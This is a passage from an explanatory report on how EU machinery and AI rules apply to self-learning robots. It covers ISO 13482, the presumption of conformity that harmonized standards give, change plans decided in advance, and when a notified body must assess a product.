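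The AI Act also has a useful rule for systems that continue to learn, but the Commission is not required to transfer it. Under this rule, changes that the provider specifies in advance and documents at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. The FDA accepts similar change plans for medical devices. The machinery regulation also exempts changes that the manufacturer foresees, but it does not require an assessed plan.

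### What a harmonized ISO 13482 could give

Once the Official Journal has published the reference of a harmonized standard, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This *presumption of conformity* saves the manufacturer from justifying its own solution to each requirement, although the manufacturer remains free to do so. The European version of the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 gives this presumption under the old directive, but the presumption does not carry over automatically to the new regulation.

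The revised edition does not appear to have gained it either. The catalog entry for the European draft from ISO (2024) lists both the directive and the regulation as related legislation, which suggests that the draft is meant to serve both. But ISO's page listed the revision as still in its approval phase, and the Commission can cite only a finished standard. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that in April the Commission had not yet published its first decision citing standards under the new regulation.

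The Commission was then finishing a review of around 670 standards and planned to attach restrictions to those that did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. Such a restriction would suit ISO 13482. A manufacturer could rely on the standard for stability, sharp edges and stopping, but would have to show separately that a learning robot stays within its defined task and that its settings cannot change dangerously. The standard's draft revision has no clauses on learning or updates, so it could not give a presumption of conformity on these points even if the Commission cited it in full.

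Standards written for the AI Act may fill part of the gap. Until the Commission cites machinery standards on high-risk AI, the Omnibus lets manufacturers use AI Act standards to be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Ståhl and Romani accept that this provides some continuity, but point out that a standard cannot create a protection that is not in the law.

Part A does not allow manufacturers to assess their own products, so a self-evolving safety function would need a notified body even if there were a perfect standard. A standard could still lead to a change in the law, because the Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B, and the lack of harmonized standards is one of the grounds for keeping a category in Part A. Another ground is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, so the Commission would also need evidence that the methods for assessing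 learned safety functions work.
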